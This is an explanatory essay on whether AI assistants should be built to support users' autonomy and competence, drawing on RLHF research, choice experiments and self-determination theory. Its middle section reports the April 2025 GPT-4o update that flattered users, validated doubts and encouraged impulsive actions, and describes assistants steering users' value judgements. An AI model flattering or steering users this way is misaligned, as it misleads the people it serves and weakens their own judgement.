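# Should AI systems be designed to support human autonomy and competence?

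## What would it mean for an AI system to support autonomy and competence?

Autonomy means directing one's life by choices and values one endorses. Competence, in the context of AI, means what a person can do without the AI system's help. Philosophers have argued about autonomy since the Enlightenment, and psychologists have studied both for decades. Whether AI systems should support them is a newer question, and it has become a practical one because hundreds of millions of people now bring work and decisions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies can design these assistants simply to do whatever the user asks as well as possible, or they can also take into account what the user will still be able to do and decide after a year of such help.

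In one hypothetical case, a trainee programmer lets an AI assistant write all her code. She pastes in each task, submits the output, passes her reviews and thinks she is getting good at the job. In another, a man who has not spoken to his brother in years asks an assistant what to say to him. The assistant drafts a warm apology, which he thinks is perfect and sends unchanged.

Both cases have real counterparts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 participants, in which students with AI help averaged 0.89 on a coding assessment and students without it averaged 0.69. But when asked immediately afterwards to recall a line of their own code, 85% of the unaided students did so accurately, compared with 48% of the aided students. Cases like the brother's appear in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million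 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It describes about 50 in which people sent AI-drafted or AI-coached messages to partners, exes and relatives, often regretting it at once with remarks like "it wasn't me". Such cases were very rare in the data, though the method could only detect them when people came back and said so.

### What the two people keep and what they lose

The man himself decided to get in touch, ask for help and press send, but he let the assistant decide what to say. He therefore gave up some choice autonomy, which is making a decision oneself instead of having someone or something else make it. Whether he also lost authenticity, the match between a person's judgements or actions and that person's own values, depends on facts about him that no transcript would show. He may really be sorry, and the draft may say so better than he could have. But if he believes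 on reflection that his brother owes the apology, he has sent something false.

Suppose instead that he writes every word himself, but only after an evening of chat in which he picked up the idea from the assistant that his brother is a narcissist. He has kept his choice autonomy but may well have lost his authenticity. What Sharma and colleagues call situational disempowerment includes holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not one's own, and acting against one's values.

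Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a value one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competency conditions and authenticity conditions. "Competency" here means general capacities such as rational thought and self-control, rather than a specific skill like the trainee's ability to program. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies both kinds of condition within a single field of skill. Under Harry Frankfurt's account of authenticity, the best known, a desire is authentic if the person wholeheartedly wants to be moved by it. But an influence strong enough to change what the man wants may also change what he wants to want, and testing that against a still higher desire starts a regress. Other philosophers look instead at how he came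 to hold the value. This seems to handle the narcissist case better, but it requires a record of influences that people rarely have.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person who freely chooses to delegate remains autonomous. If the man decides, calmly and under no pressure, to let the assistant handle all his family correspondence, he is still autonomous on a procedural account because of how he reached the decision. On accounts that require "substantive independence", he is not autonomous, however freely he chose. Critics object that these accounts end up reserving the word "autonomous" for ways of life the theorist approves of.

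The trainee's problem is mostly one of competence. Her working code doesn't show what she could do without the assistant, yet she now feels more effective. A questionnaire about how capable people feel would measure only that feeling, not their actual competence. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, similarly distinguish autonomy from a sense of autonomy, which can be mistaken. Working with AI does not always make people feel more capable, though. In the survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said that when they worked with AI, they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do.

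### Wanting, needing and being good

Defenders of autonomy and competence often run three claims together:

- People want autonomy and competence for their own sake.
- People need them in order to live well.
- They are good whether or not anyone wants or needs them.

Philosophers use the phrase "for its own sake" to explain intrinsic value, the value that something has apart from what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a chain of questions in which one keeps asking what is good about a thing until the only answer left is that it just is good. If the trainee wants to program well because programmers earn well, the next question is what is good about earning well, and the chain continues from there.

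Testing whether people want choice for its own sake requires decisions in which everything else is equal. An experimenter can test whether someone would give up some money to make a decision herself when the result would be just as good either way. The experimenter has to rule out other reasons she might have, such as distrust of whoever would decide for her or a hope of doing better. Surveys help less, because someone who says "I like to decide for myself" has usually not separated these reasons.

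Self-determination theory in psychology is the best-known version of the claim that people need autonomy and competence. It treats both as basic psychological needs, which people require for motivation and well-being whether or not they want them. Testing this would mean comparing how people fare with more and less of each, ideally where chance decides who gets which. The most important results would be those for people who say they don't care about autonomy or competence. If only the people who want autonomy suffer without it, their suffering could be explained by a frustrated want, and researchers would not have shown that autonomy is a need.

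No experiment could establish that autonomy is good in itself. The philosopher G. E. Moore considered the proposal that "good" just means what we desire to desire, and answered that one can still sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. If he was right, a poll could not settle whether autonomy is good, even if everyone wanted it or no one cared about it. The question has to be argued from cases. Moore's test was to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would be good. A looser version compares two equally pleasant and successful lives, one directed by the person living it and the other run from start to finish by a wise assistant. Many people will think the self-directed life better, but those who don't have not made a factual mistake that an experiment could correct.

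William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, one of the most comprehensive, includes freedom, self-expression and "power and experiences of achievement". Even a list this favorable to autonomy and competence can still leave the trainee's case open, because she already has the experience of achievement.

The choice of claim makes a practical difference. Suppose the trainee is thriving and has no wish to program unaided. Then neither her wants nor her needs give a reason to protect her skill. The only remaining reason would be that competence is good regardless of what she wants or needs, and that would have to be enough to justify pressing the skill on her.

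What someone "wants" can mean her stated, revealed or reflective preference. The trainee's stated preference is to become a good programmer. Her choices suggest a revealed preference for finished solutions, since she takes one every time. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after informed thought, knowing for instance how she would do in an interview without the assistant. All three are poor guides, for different reasons. She can state a goal without being committed to it. A choice she makes just before a deadline may reflect time pressure more than her values. And nobody can observe her reflective preference directly, so it is easy for others to mistake their own views for hers.

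### How approval gets into training

A language model is first trained on a huge body of text to continue text. To turn one into an assistant, developers have commonly used reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did it. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever text-based tasks they liked and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. A separate group of conversations dealt with harmful requests. The researchers then trained a second model, the preference model, to predict these picks. Finally, they had the preference model score the assistant's replies and adjusted the assistant to make higher-scoring replies more likely.

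The score has a definite meaning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which uses the same kind of training, the difference between the scores of two replies stands for the log odds that a human rater will prefer one to the other. With scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ this gives

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point gives reply A about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%.

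Training therefore increases the estimated chance that a person would pick a reply on reading it. The choice comes before anyone can see whether the trainee can write a working program on her own next spring, or how the brother answers. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, and a rater who values learning could prefer a hint to a solution. But the method has no term for autonomy or competence, so they affect training only as far as raters happen to think of them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes the general point that feedback developers collect at the moment of interaction trains systems towards whatever correlates with immediate approval.

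There is some evidence that the difference matters. *RLHS* (2025) compared standard training with a variant that collects feedback after simulating the outcome. Standard training scored higher on immediate satisfaction but lower on ratings in hindsight and on a measure of the user's true utility.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to its model GPT‑4o. The update's training had included an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was more tentative about the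 cause, saying that several changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the model before launch had seemed to like it, so the company went ahead even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The episode concerned flattery rather than skill, but it shows that relying on users' approval can lead a company to release a model it later judges to be worse.

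Approval is only part of what developers optimise. OpenAI's list of considerations also includes correctness, safety and fit with its written specification of how models should behave, and Sharma and colleagues note that training now often uses synthetic data generated from such documents. They also tested a standard preference model on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generating 32 replies to each. Selecting replies by the model's score did not much change the share that were disempowering. Their grader was noisy, so the result is tentative, but it is roughly what one would expect from a score with no term for autonomy.

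### The argument, and where the objections land

The case for building autonomy and competence into the design of AI systems runs like this:

1. People value autonomy and competence for their own sake.
2. AI systems should serve what people value.
3. AI systems that developers build for task success and user approval do not reliably serve autonomy and competence.
4. Therefore designers should protect autonomy and competence directly.

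One objection to premise 1 is based on behaviour. People say that they want to run their own lives, yet they readily hand over choices and often give high ratings to replies that make choices for them. If what people do is a better guide to their values than what they say, they may value autonomy only as a means to other things, or only when they have to give up little for it. A narrower objection is that competence may not matter even if autonomy does. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, and give the example that few people who have GPS miss being able to navigate by the stars. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a coder's loss of unaided skill may not be a problem if she produces better code with the assistant than she ever did alone. A defender of premise 1 therefore needs to explain which skills matter, and the skill the trainee lost may not be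 one of them.

If premise 1 fails, the argument can rest instead on what people need, or on what is good whether or not people want it. Premise 2 must then become the claim that AI systems should serve people's needs, or the good, even against people's wishes. Critics could object that this is paternalistic, because it means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good.

Premise 2 also has a problem, because "what people value" could refer to any of the three kinds of preference. If it means revealed preferences, the trainee's assistant already serves her perfectly. The argument works only if her stated or reflective preference takes priority, and that priority needs to be justified.

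Premise 3 is the most clearly empirical. An objector can say that approval and task success are good enough proxies, because people who end up worse off will complain or switch to another product, and because ordinary assistants can teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised people's scores on a later test they took without it. Since the premise is qualified by "not reliably", one such result doesn't refute it, but a consistent run of them would.

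One can also accept all three premises and reject the inference to 4. People value speed, good results and a brother who writes back, and protecting autonomy and competence directly may take away more of these than the protection is worth. This worry grows if AI systems come to make better decisions and do better work than the people they serve. Strictly, the argument also needs the premise that designers can protect autonomy and competence without giving up too much else that people value.

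### How much the conclusion asks for

"Protect" in line 4 could mean three things:

- **Do not undermine.** The assistant drafts the message the man asked for, without flattering him or supplying a diagnosis of his brother.
- **Preserve.** Designers try to keep his autonomy and competence from declining even when his own habits are what wears them down, for instance by having the assistant ask what he wants to say before it drafts anything.
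- **Increase.** The assistant helps him to work out what he thinks of the quarrel and to put it in his own words, so that he needs less help the next time.

Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish respecting autonomy from promoting it, and hold that the duty to respect it is weighty but can give way to weightier duties. Its weight also depends on the stakes. A red light interferes with a driver, for example, but hardly anyone considers that a violation of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which acts as a barrier to unchecked paternalism, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, achieve. This distinction explains why the demand to increase autonomy is much more contentious than the demand not to undermine it. An assistant that refuses a plain request in order to move someone towards the ideal may fail to respect the basic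 autonomy that person already has.

The trainee's case illustrates why even the weakest demand, "do not undermine", is stronger than it looks. She had little skill when she started, so an assistant that leaves her skill unchanged has preserved all the competence she had. But it has undermined her compared with the programmer she would have become by struggling through the work herself. Deskilling includes failing to acquire a skill as well as losing one, and for a beginner the worry is almost entirely about failing to acquire it. Anyone who says that AI systems should at least do no damage has to say which comparison they mean. If they mean the programmer she would have become, then avoiding damage to beginners already requires something close to teaching them.

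## Do people value making their own choices for its own sake?

Economists call the practical gain from deciding for oneself the instrumental benefit of choosing, and experimenters have to separate it from any intrinsic value. In the simplest model, a person pays a price $p$ to keep a decision when

$$B + d > p$$

Here $B$ is how much better she expects the result to be if she decides, and $d$ is what deciding is worth to her apart from the result. We can learn at most the sum of the two from everyday behaviour. A man who turns down a financial adviser may do so only because he expects much better results on his own, in which case $B$ is large and $d$ is zero. For people who would rather not decide, $d$ can be negative.

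Experimenters can isolate $d$ by measuring the value of the results separately and subtracting it, or by offering only options that the person likes equally, so that $B$ is zero.

### Keeping a project or handing it over

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) measured that value by subtraction. Participants, mostly students in Zurich, played a game in which a "principal" starts out with the right to run a project and can hand that right to an "agent". Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and then an effort level. The principal usually earns more from one version and the agent from the other. The effort level is a number that sets the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and higher numbers cost more. In one round, success paid the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under the agent's, and failure paid her 100 either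 way.

The researchers asked the principal to name the minimum effort she would require from the agent before handing him the project. The agent secretly committed to an effort level, and he got the project only if that level met her minimum. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she would be equally happy to hand over the project or keep it, much as a seller sets a reserve price at the lowest sum she would accept. That minimum doesn't depend on how hard she expects the agent to work, whereas a yes-or-no answer about delegating would.

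Suppose she would choose an effort of 50 herself, which costs 25 points, and demands an effort of at least 60 from the agent. Keeping the project gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points, an average of 135. If she delegates and the agent just meets her demand and picks the version he prefers, she has a 60% chance of 190 points and a 40% chance of 100, an average of 154. By setting her minimum at 60, she has declared herself indifferent between these two options, so something other than money seems to make up the 19-point difference. Had she demanded only 40, delegating would have averaged 136, just 1 point more than keeping the project.

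Averages are a crude measure, though, because a cautious person may prefer a smaller but safer prospect. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers turned each principal's decisions from ten rounds into 20 lotteries, one for keeping and one for delegating in each round. They asked her for the smallest sure payment she would take in place of each lottery. They shuffled the lotteries and did not tell her where they came from, so that she would value only the payoffs, including the other player's in case she cared about those. Since she had been indifferent in the game, it follows that

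$$\text{value of the keeping lottery} + \text{intrinsic value} = \text{value of the delegating lottery}$$

On average, the 69 principals valued the delegating lotteries 16.7% more than the keeping lotteries. The gap was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%, and the average gap was positive in all ten rounds. A few principals named the lowest possible minimum, and the method can't show whether they would have paid to be rid of the decision. That could inflate the average, but the researchers almost never found such people in a control treatment.

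The gap was larger when the two players' interests were aligned than when they conflicted. If principals enjoyed the power to get their way against the agent, one would expect the opposite. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making decisions that also benefit the other person. Their method measures only the difference between the two positions, so it can't show whether principals liked being in charge or disliked being subject to the agent's decisions.

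### Paying to choose between equals

When the Zurich principals gave up a choice, they also let the agent decide how much effort to make and what both of them could earn. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) tested choice autonomy more narrowly, using options that each participant liked equally.

In the first step, participants chose ten times between two lotteries. Lottery A stayed the same throughout, with a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600, for an average of 1,350. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize at even odds. An algorithm varied the larger prize to find the point at which the participant switched from A to B, and checked whether her answers were consistent. In the second step, she learned that she would get either A or the version of B she liked as much as A. She could choose between them herself at a price, or let another participant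 choose for her, who received the same fee whichever lottery was picked. Over ten more rounds, the price varied between −600 and 600 points, with negative prices presented as a bonus for choosing herself.

For example, a participant might prefer A when B's prize is below 2,300 points and B when it is above. At 2,300, B averages 1,450 points, more than A, but she dislikes the extra risk, so she likes the two equally. If she cares only about results, she should pay nothing to choose between them. If she instead pays to choose when it costs 60 points but delegates when it costs 80, her $d$ is about 70 points, or 5% of A's average payout.

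That is close to the mean among the 1,422 online participants, which was 67 points, also 5%. But people differed a lot:

- **53.8% valued choosing.** They would pay 14% of A's average payoff to choose for themselves.
- **19.1% placed no value on it either way.**
- **27.1% were averse to choosing.** They would give up 9% to have someone else choose.

The median was only 12 points, so the mean owes a good deal to people with a strong wish to choose.

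In another version, participants could leave the decision to a coin toss instead of a person. The average premium for choosing fell by half, to 33 points, and among the most consistent participants it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Much of the original premium therefore seems to come from not wanting another person to decide. It is debatable whether leaving a decision to a coin gives up any choice autonomy, since one can describe it as choosing a gamble.

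The premium was also unrelated to five standard survey measures, including scales for self-efficacy, the desire for control and how autonomous people feel. Most of these measure how much control people think they have, so the results don't contradict each other, but a questionnaire about autonomy can't replace this kind of experiment.

### Differences between countries

*A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) looked for the same preference in large general-population samples from nine countries. The preference was widespread, but its strength differed starkly between countries. The study found no correlation with measures of individualism, though one might expect the preference to be strongest in individualistic societies. It found suggestive evidence of a correlation with power distance, a measure of how people in a country perceive hierarchical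 relationships and how much they prefer them. With only nine countries, one or two unusual ones can create or hide a correlation, so neither result is firm.

The evidence from individuals is easier to interpret. Within countries, people who put more weight on self-reliance and personal identity had a stronger preference for choosing. In experiments in France and Japan, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020, *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*) found that the motive was self-reliance rather than power or independence from others. That fits the Zurich result that conflict with the other player lowers the premium. It fits less well with the coin-toss result, which suggests that another person's presence matters. Motives may differ between tasks, since running a project gives people more scope for self-reliance than picking a lottery.

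In a larger survey, *Freedom counts* (2025), Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare, as spectators, sets of opportunities for others. An overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom, which shows that the idea has wide appeal. But spectators don't have to make the choices themselves, and having many options is different from making a decision. Someone could consistently want everyone to have many options and still prefer to let another person choose for her.

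These results also do not establish whether autonomy is a need in every culture, because people can need things they would not pay for.

### A German sample that preferred fewer choices

The most important contrary evidence comes from *The Value of Choice* (Grüner and Rohde, 2022), which reports an experiment in a long-running survey of the German population. The 3,984 participants had an average age of 53. Most chose among three coin tosses, which paid €9 or €11, €7 or €14, and €5 or €17, and the rest had a fourth option as well. One group picked from the full list. The other group saw the same options with one set apart, and could either take that one immediately or go on to a second step and choose among the others. The design imitates a shopping site that puts a recommended product at the top of the page.

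People took the preselected option more often (38%) than they picked the first option from the full list (24%). The extra step should make no difference to people who care only about the payoffs, and people who enjoy choosing should take the preselected option less often. The effect was clearest for the middle coin toss, which 20% chose when it came first on the full list and 40% chose when the researchers set it apart.

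To measure this, Grüner and Rohde first estimated people's attitudes to risk from the group that saw the full list. They then estimated what percentage change in the preselected coin toss's payoffs would explain the other group's choices. A person with a value of choice of −5%, for example, treats a preselected coin toss for €9 or €11 as if it paid €9.45 or €11.55. The estimated values ranged from −11% to 8%. The average was negative, but about 41% of people had a positive value.

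Wanting to finish the survey quickly doesn't seem to explain the gap, because it barely changed when the researchers dropped the fastest quarter of participants (the shares were then 36% and 23%). Careless clicking could also raise the share, because a random click is more likely to hit a particular button when there are two than when there are three. But it can explain at most half of the 20-point rise for the middle coin toss. Random clickers would pick that toss from a list of three a third of the time, and only 20% of people picked it, so at most 60% of them can have been clicking at random. Going from three buttons to two would then raise the share by at most 10 percentage points.

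The 41% estimate is less certain than the shift from 24% to 38%. Each person decided only once whether to take the preselected option, so the researchers could not measure how much any individual valued choice. They inferred the spread of values from a statistical model that assumes a particular shape for it. Freundt and colleagues could estimate a value for each participant from ten decisions, but the German sample is much closer to a general population than theirs.

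### Why the results point in different directions

The experiments differ in what happens to a person who doesn't choose. The percentages in this table are not strictly comparable, because the researchers calculated them on different bases.

| If the participant doesn't choose | Average value of choosing | Value it | Averse to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs the project | +16.7% | 83% | 16% |
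| A stranger picks the lottery | +5% | 54% | 27% |
| A coin picks the lottery | about +2% | 47% | 31% |
| She takes a preselected option | negative | about 41% | about 59% |

People value choosing less as the other person's role shrinks. In the German experiment, participants make the decision themselves. A participant who accepts the preselected coin toss has seen the alternatives and decided against them, so she keeps her choice autonomy and only saves a step. People who dislike having others decide for them therefore have no reason to avoid the preselected option.

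Effort probably matters too. When Freundt and colleagues asked their participants to pay, the participants had already seen similar lotteries ten times and liked the two on offer equally. They could choose without much thought and with little risk of choosing badly. The German participants faced unfamiliar options that were not equally good for them. If the effort of thinking about the options reduces the value of choosing by $k$, the German results measure $d - k$, which can be negative even when $d$ is positive.

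An experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux, which Grüner and Rohde discuss, supports the same conclusion. People named prices for sets of media websites, from which they would later have to pick one site. On average, they valued a set less than its best site alone, and only 25–30% put a positive value on having the choice. Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that people may have feared making a bad pick later.

The samples and countries also differ. Freundt and Herz found stark differences between countries, so nationality could explain part of the gap. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run both designs on the same people.

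If the explanation based on the designs is right, the premise that people value autonomy for its own sake is too broad. Many people mind when someone else makes their decisions, but far fewer want to make more decisions than they have to, and a substantial minority would pay to make fewer. An assistant that recommends one option and leaves the others open could satisfy most people, though we don't yet know whether they regard an AI system as more like a stranger, a coin or a shopping site.

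### Could the premium be a mistake?

Freundt and colleagues' method works only if the participant values the two lotteries equally. If the algorithm gets her switching point wrong, she slightly prefers one lottery and gains something by choosing it, which can only make choosing look more valuable. But the team estimated this gain at about 1% of the lottery's value for participants who were at least moderately consistent, and the average premium was slightly higher among the most consistent half, at 5.6%, than in the full sample. Participants who kept the choice also split almost evenly between the lotteries, 49.3% to 50.7%, as expected if they had no preference.

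Random mistakes in the second step would distort the shares more than the average, because they would make some indifferent people appear to value choosing and others appear averse to it. Among the most consistent participants, 22% were averse to choosing, compared with 27% overall, while the share who valued it stayed at about 55%. So some of the apparent aversion may be noise, but probably not most of it.

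Another possible mistake is the illusion of control, the belief that one's own involvement improves one's luck. Bartling and colleagues tested for it by asking principals what they would pay to roll the dice that determined their earnings, rather than have the experimenter roll them. Of the principals, 91% would pay nothing, and those who would pay more did not place a higher intrinsic value on control. This is good evidence against a general belief that rolling the dice oneself improves one's luck, although someone could still feel that a lottery she picked herself is luckier.

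Freundt and colleagues say their experiment can't rule out an explanation unrelated to autonomy. Some people may like or dislike randomness, and a stranger's pick is random from the participant's point of view. A dislike of randomness alone would not obviously explain why the premium was twice as large for a stranger as for a coin, but participants knew the coin's odds and not the stranger's, which might explain the difference.

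The average online premium was also tiny, at less than seven pence, and people may give up that much on a whim. In a laboratory version with higher pay, the average was about 22 Swiss centimes and the median was zero, although the difference from the online results was not statistically significant. The Zurich experiment gives more reason to think that the premium is not limited to trivial amounts, because the intrinsic value roughly doubled when the researchers doubled all the payoffs. But participants there earned about $80 on average, so the stakes were still far lower than in decisions about a house or a medical treatment.

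None of these experiments tested long menus. Psychologists use "choice overload" for the finding that large selections attract consumers but leave them less satisfied with what they pick. In *Money. For nothing?*, participants could pay to shrink a set of lotteries, leave the decision to chance, or avoid deciding altogether, and the size of the set affected how much they would pay. We therefore can't infer what people would pay to choose among fifty lotteries from what they pay to choose between two. People who feel overloaded may also still want to make the decision themselves. Someone facing fifty pension funds, for example, may want help narrowing them to three but still want to make the final choice herself.

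### From lotteries to careers and partners

The experiments don't support applying the 5% premium to salaries and concluding that a person earning €50,000 would give up €2,500 a year to choose her own job. Lotteries are useful in these experiments because researchers can adjust them until a participant likes two of them equally, which they can't do with careers. Some studies of real careers suggest that entrepreneurs and scientists accept lower earnings in return for more independence. But as Freundt and colleagues point out, these studies attribute to autonomy whatever pay gap their other variables fail to explain, so they can't distinguish an entrepreneur who loves being her own boss from one who overestimates her chances of getting rich.

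Choosing a partner is harder to study than choosing a lottery. A lottery pays the same whoever picks it, but a marriage that someone's parents arranged and one that she chose may be different marriages to her, even if they join the same two people. If so, choosing changes the value of the result, and researchers can't hold the result fixed while they vary who chooses. Bartling and colleagues mention Robert Nozick's argument that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans. If he is right, choosing could matter far more in a life than in a lottery, and the premium measured in the laboratory would seriously underestimate its value.

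The error could also be in the opposite direction, because important choices can go badly and people then have to live with having made them. Grüner and Rohde review studies with hypothetical outcomes in which people were more satisfied with a result when they had chosen it themselves. This advantage disappeared when the outcomes involved losses or when people disliked all the options. But even people who disliked all the options preferred to choose for themselves.

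Freundt and colleagues add that the value of a choice may depend on how many choices a person already has. If autonomy works like most goods, each additional choice is worth less than the one before. Someone who makes decisions all day may then pay nothing for one more, or even pay to avoid it, but still give up a great deal to keep other people from running her life. The experiments measure only how much people value the additional choice.

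## Do people need autonomy and competence to live well?

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed since the 1970s, holds that people need autonomy and competence much as they need vitamins. Someone who dislikes fruit still gets scurvy without vitamin C, and how much they would pay for a lemon doesn't predict how ill they will be. Willingness to pay for a choice is therefore poor evidence for or against a need for autonomy.

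### What makes something a need

*The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) describes needs as innate and necessary for psychological growth, integrity and well-being. A preference doesn't have to be innate or necessary. For example, someone who longs to be famous can live well without becoming famous.

The theory has a third need, relatedness, which means caring connections with other people. In *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, Martela and Ryan (2023) call the empirical case for these three needs relatively strong but consider the exact nature and number of needs open to debate.

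The theory defines both needs more narrowly than the words suggest. People satisfy the need for autonomy when they experience what they do as voluntary and endorse it, even if they don't make every decision themselves. A man can calmly let an assistant handle his family correspondence and still satisfy this need, but he may not satisfy it if he writes every letter himself out of guilt. People satisfy the need for competence when they feel effective, so "competence" in the theory means felt competence.

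The theory predicts that people will be less motivated, perform worse and feel worse when something thwarts these needs. *Autonomy-Supportive Teaching and Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction among School Students* describes frustrated autonomy as feeling controlled by pressure from outside or from oneself, and frustrated competence as a sense of failure and doubt about one's ability. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) note that newer measures also distinguish frustrated needs from those that are merely unfulfilled. An AI assistant that finishes all of a trainee programmer's work is unlikely to make her feel like a failure, so if it harms her in the theory's terms, it probably does so by leaving a need unfulfilled.

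### What the questionnaires show

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) combined 881 independent samples, totaling 443,556 participants. The studies measured how far teachers, managers, coaches, parents or friends supported people's needs, and correlated this with how those people felt and performed. Supporting autonomy includes offering choices, giving reasons for requests and avoiding pressure. Supporting competence includes setting clear goals, giving useful feedback and matching tasks to ability.

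| Correlation with | Support for autonomy | Support for competence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of the matching need | .57 | .48 |
| Positive mood | .39 | .49 |
| Life satisfaction | .42 | .46 |
| Performance of all kinds | .19 | .14 |
| Academic performance | .19 | .03 |

A correlation of .42 means that support for autonomy statistically accounts for about 18% of the variation in life satisfaction, which is a lot for a single factor in psychology. The figures for competence are less secure because only three samples, with 1,125 people in total, linked support for competence to life satisfaction, compared with 44 for autonomy.

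These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that anyone needs autonomy or competence. More than 70% of the studies measured everything at one point in time, so we can't tell what caused what. A manager may give more freedom to employees who are already thriving. Slemp and colleagues acknowledge this. A related meta-analysis of 637 samples in education (Howard, Slemp and Wang, 2024) found that teachers and parents who are doing well come across as more supportive.

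Another worry is common-method bias. If the same person fills in every scale on the same afternoon, a good mood or a habit of ticking high numbers will raise all the scores together. The data show signs of this. Satisfaction of autonomy and satisfaction of competence correlate at .72, so the scales only partly distinguish the two needs. The correlation between support for autonomy and satisfaction of autonomy also falls by about .014 for each month between the two measurements. If that decline is steady, a gap of a year lowers the correlation by about .17.

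Self-report bias probably doesn't explain the whole relationship, though. Support for autonomy correlates at .28 with people's ratings of their own performance and at .20 with objective measures such as grades and test scores. The drop suggests that self-report inflates the relationship, but much of it remains. We can't check life satisfaction the same way because it has no objective measure.

Even a perfect correlation between autonomy and well-being wouldn't show whether autonomy is a need or just something most people want. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues tested this in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2015). They asked 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States how far their needs were satisfied or frustrated, and how much they wanted each need satisfied. In all four countries, satisfaction predicted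 well-being and frustration predicted ill-being, and the relationships were about as strong for people with little desire for autonomy or competence as for people with a lot. This is the most direct evidence that these are needs rather than wants. But it is again a correlation between questionnaire answers, and people who say they don't much want autonomy may say so only because they have never had to go without it.

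### Changing how autonomous or capable people feel

Experiments can separate cause from effect. In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot called Chati ask people for help with designing a messaging app. Chati stressed to some participants, chosen at random, that helping was optional, and gave the others no such option. Separately, it told some participants why their answers were valuable and how it would use them, and only thanked the rest. A control group didn't help.

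Mood rose by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale among participants who got feedback meant to make them feel competent, and fell by 0.18 points among helpers who didn't. The results for autonomy were almost the same, with a rise of 0.18 and a fall of 0.20. Both treatments also reduced loneliness.

The result for competence is more convincing than the one for autonomy. The researchers left out 93 people who declined to help. If most of them had been told they could decline, the "autonomy" group consisted mainly of willing helpers, while the comparison group still included people who would have preferred to stop. Willing helpers might have ended up in a better mood anyway. The session also took only 15 to 20 minutes, so the experiment shows that feeling free and useful lifts people's mood, but not whether they need these feelings over a lifetime.

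Longer experiments are harder to run, partly because it is difficult to change how well people's needs are satisfied. *Effectiveness of a team-level participatory approach aimed at improving sustainable employability* reports a randomised trial that gave long-term care workers a say in improving their working conditions. The programme had no detectable effect on their satisfaction of autonomy or competence over 12 months, though it did help with relatedness. Slemp and colleagues point to other interventions, in settings such as schools and health care, that improved motivation and well-being by training people to be more supportive. But these programmes usually change several things at once, including how warmly people treat each other.

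Together, the studies make it likely that most people feel better when they feel autonomous and capable. They cannot show that everyone needs these feelings to live well, because they compare averages.

### Is autonomy a Western ideal?

Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued in *Culture and the Self* (1991) that people in North America tend to think of themselves as independent individuals, while people in Japan and many other countries define themselves more through their relationships. If so, a need for autonomy could be an American ideal that psychologists have mistaken for human nature.

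The best-known experimental support comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999). They gave children puzzles and games and varied whether the child or someone else made choices about the activity. Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they believed that someone they trusted, such as their mother, had chosen for them.

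Defenders of the theory reply that people act autonomously when they endorse what they do, even if they follow someone else's choice. A daughter who follows her mother's advice because she shares her mother's values depends on her mother but acts autonomously. Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues tested this distinction in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They asked participants why they followed various individualist and collectivist cultural practices. In all four countries, people who followed a practice because they believed in it reported higher well-being than people who followed it because of pressure or guilt, whether the practice was individualist or collectivist.

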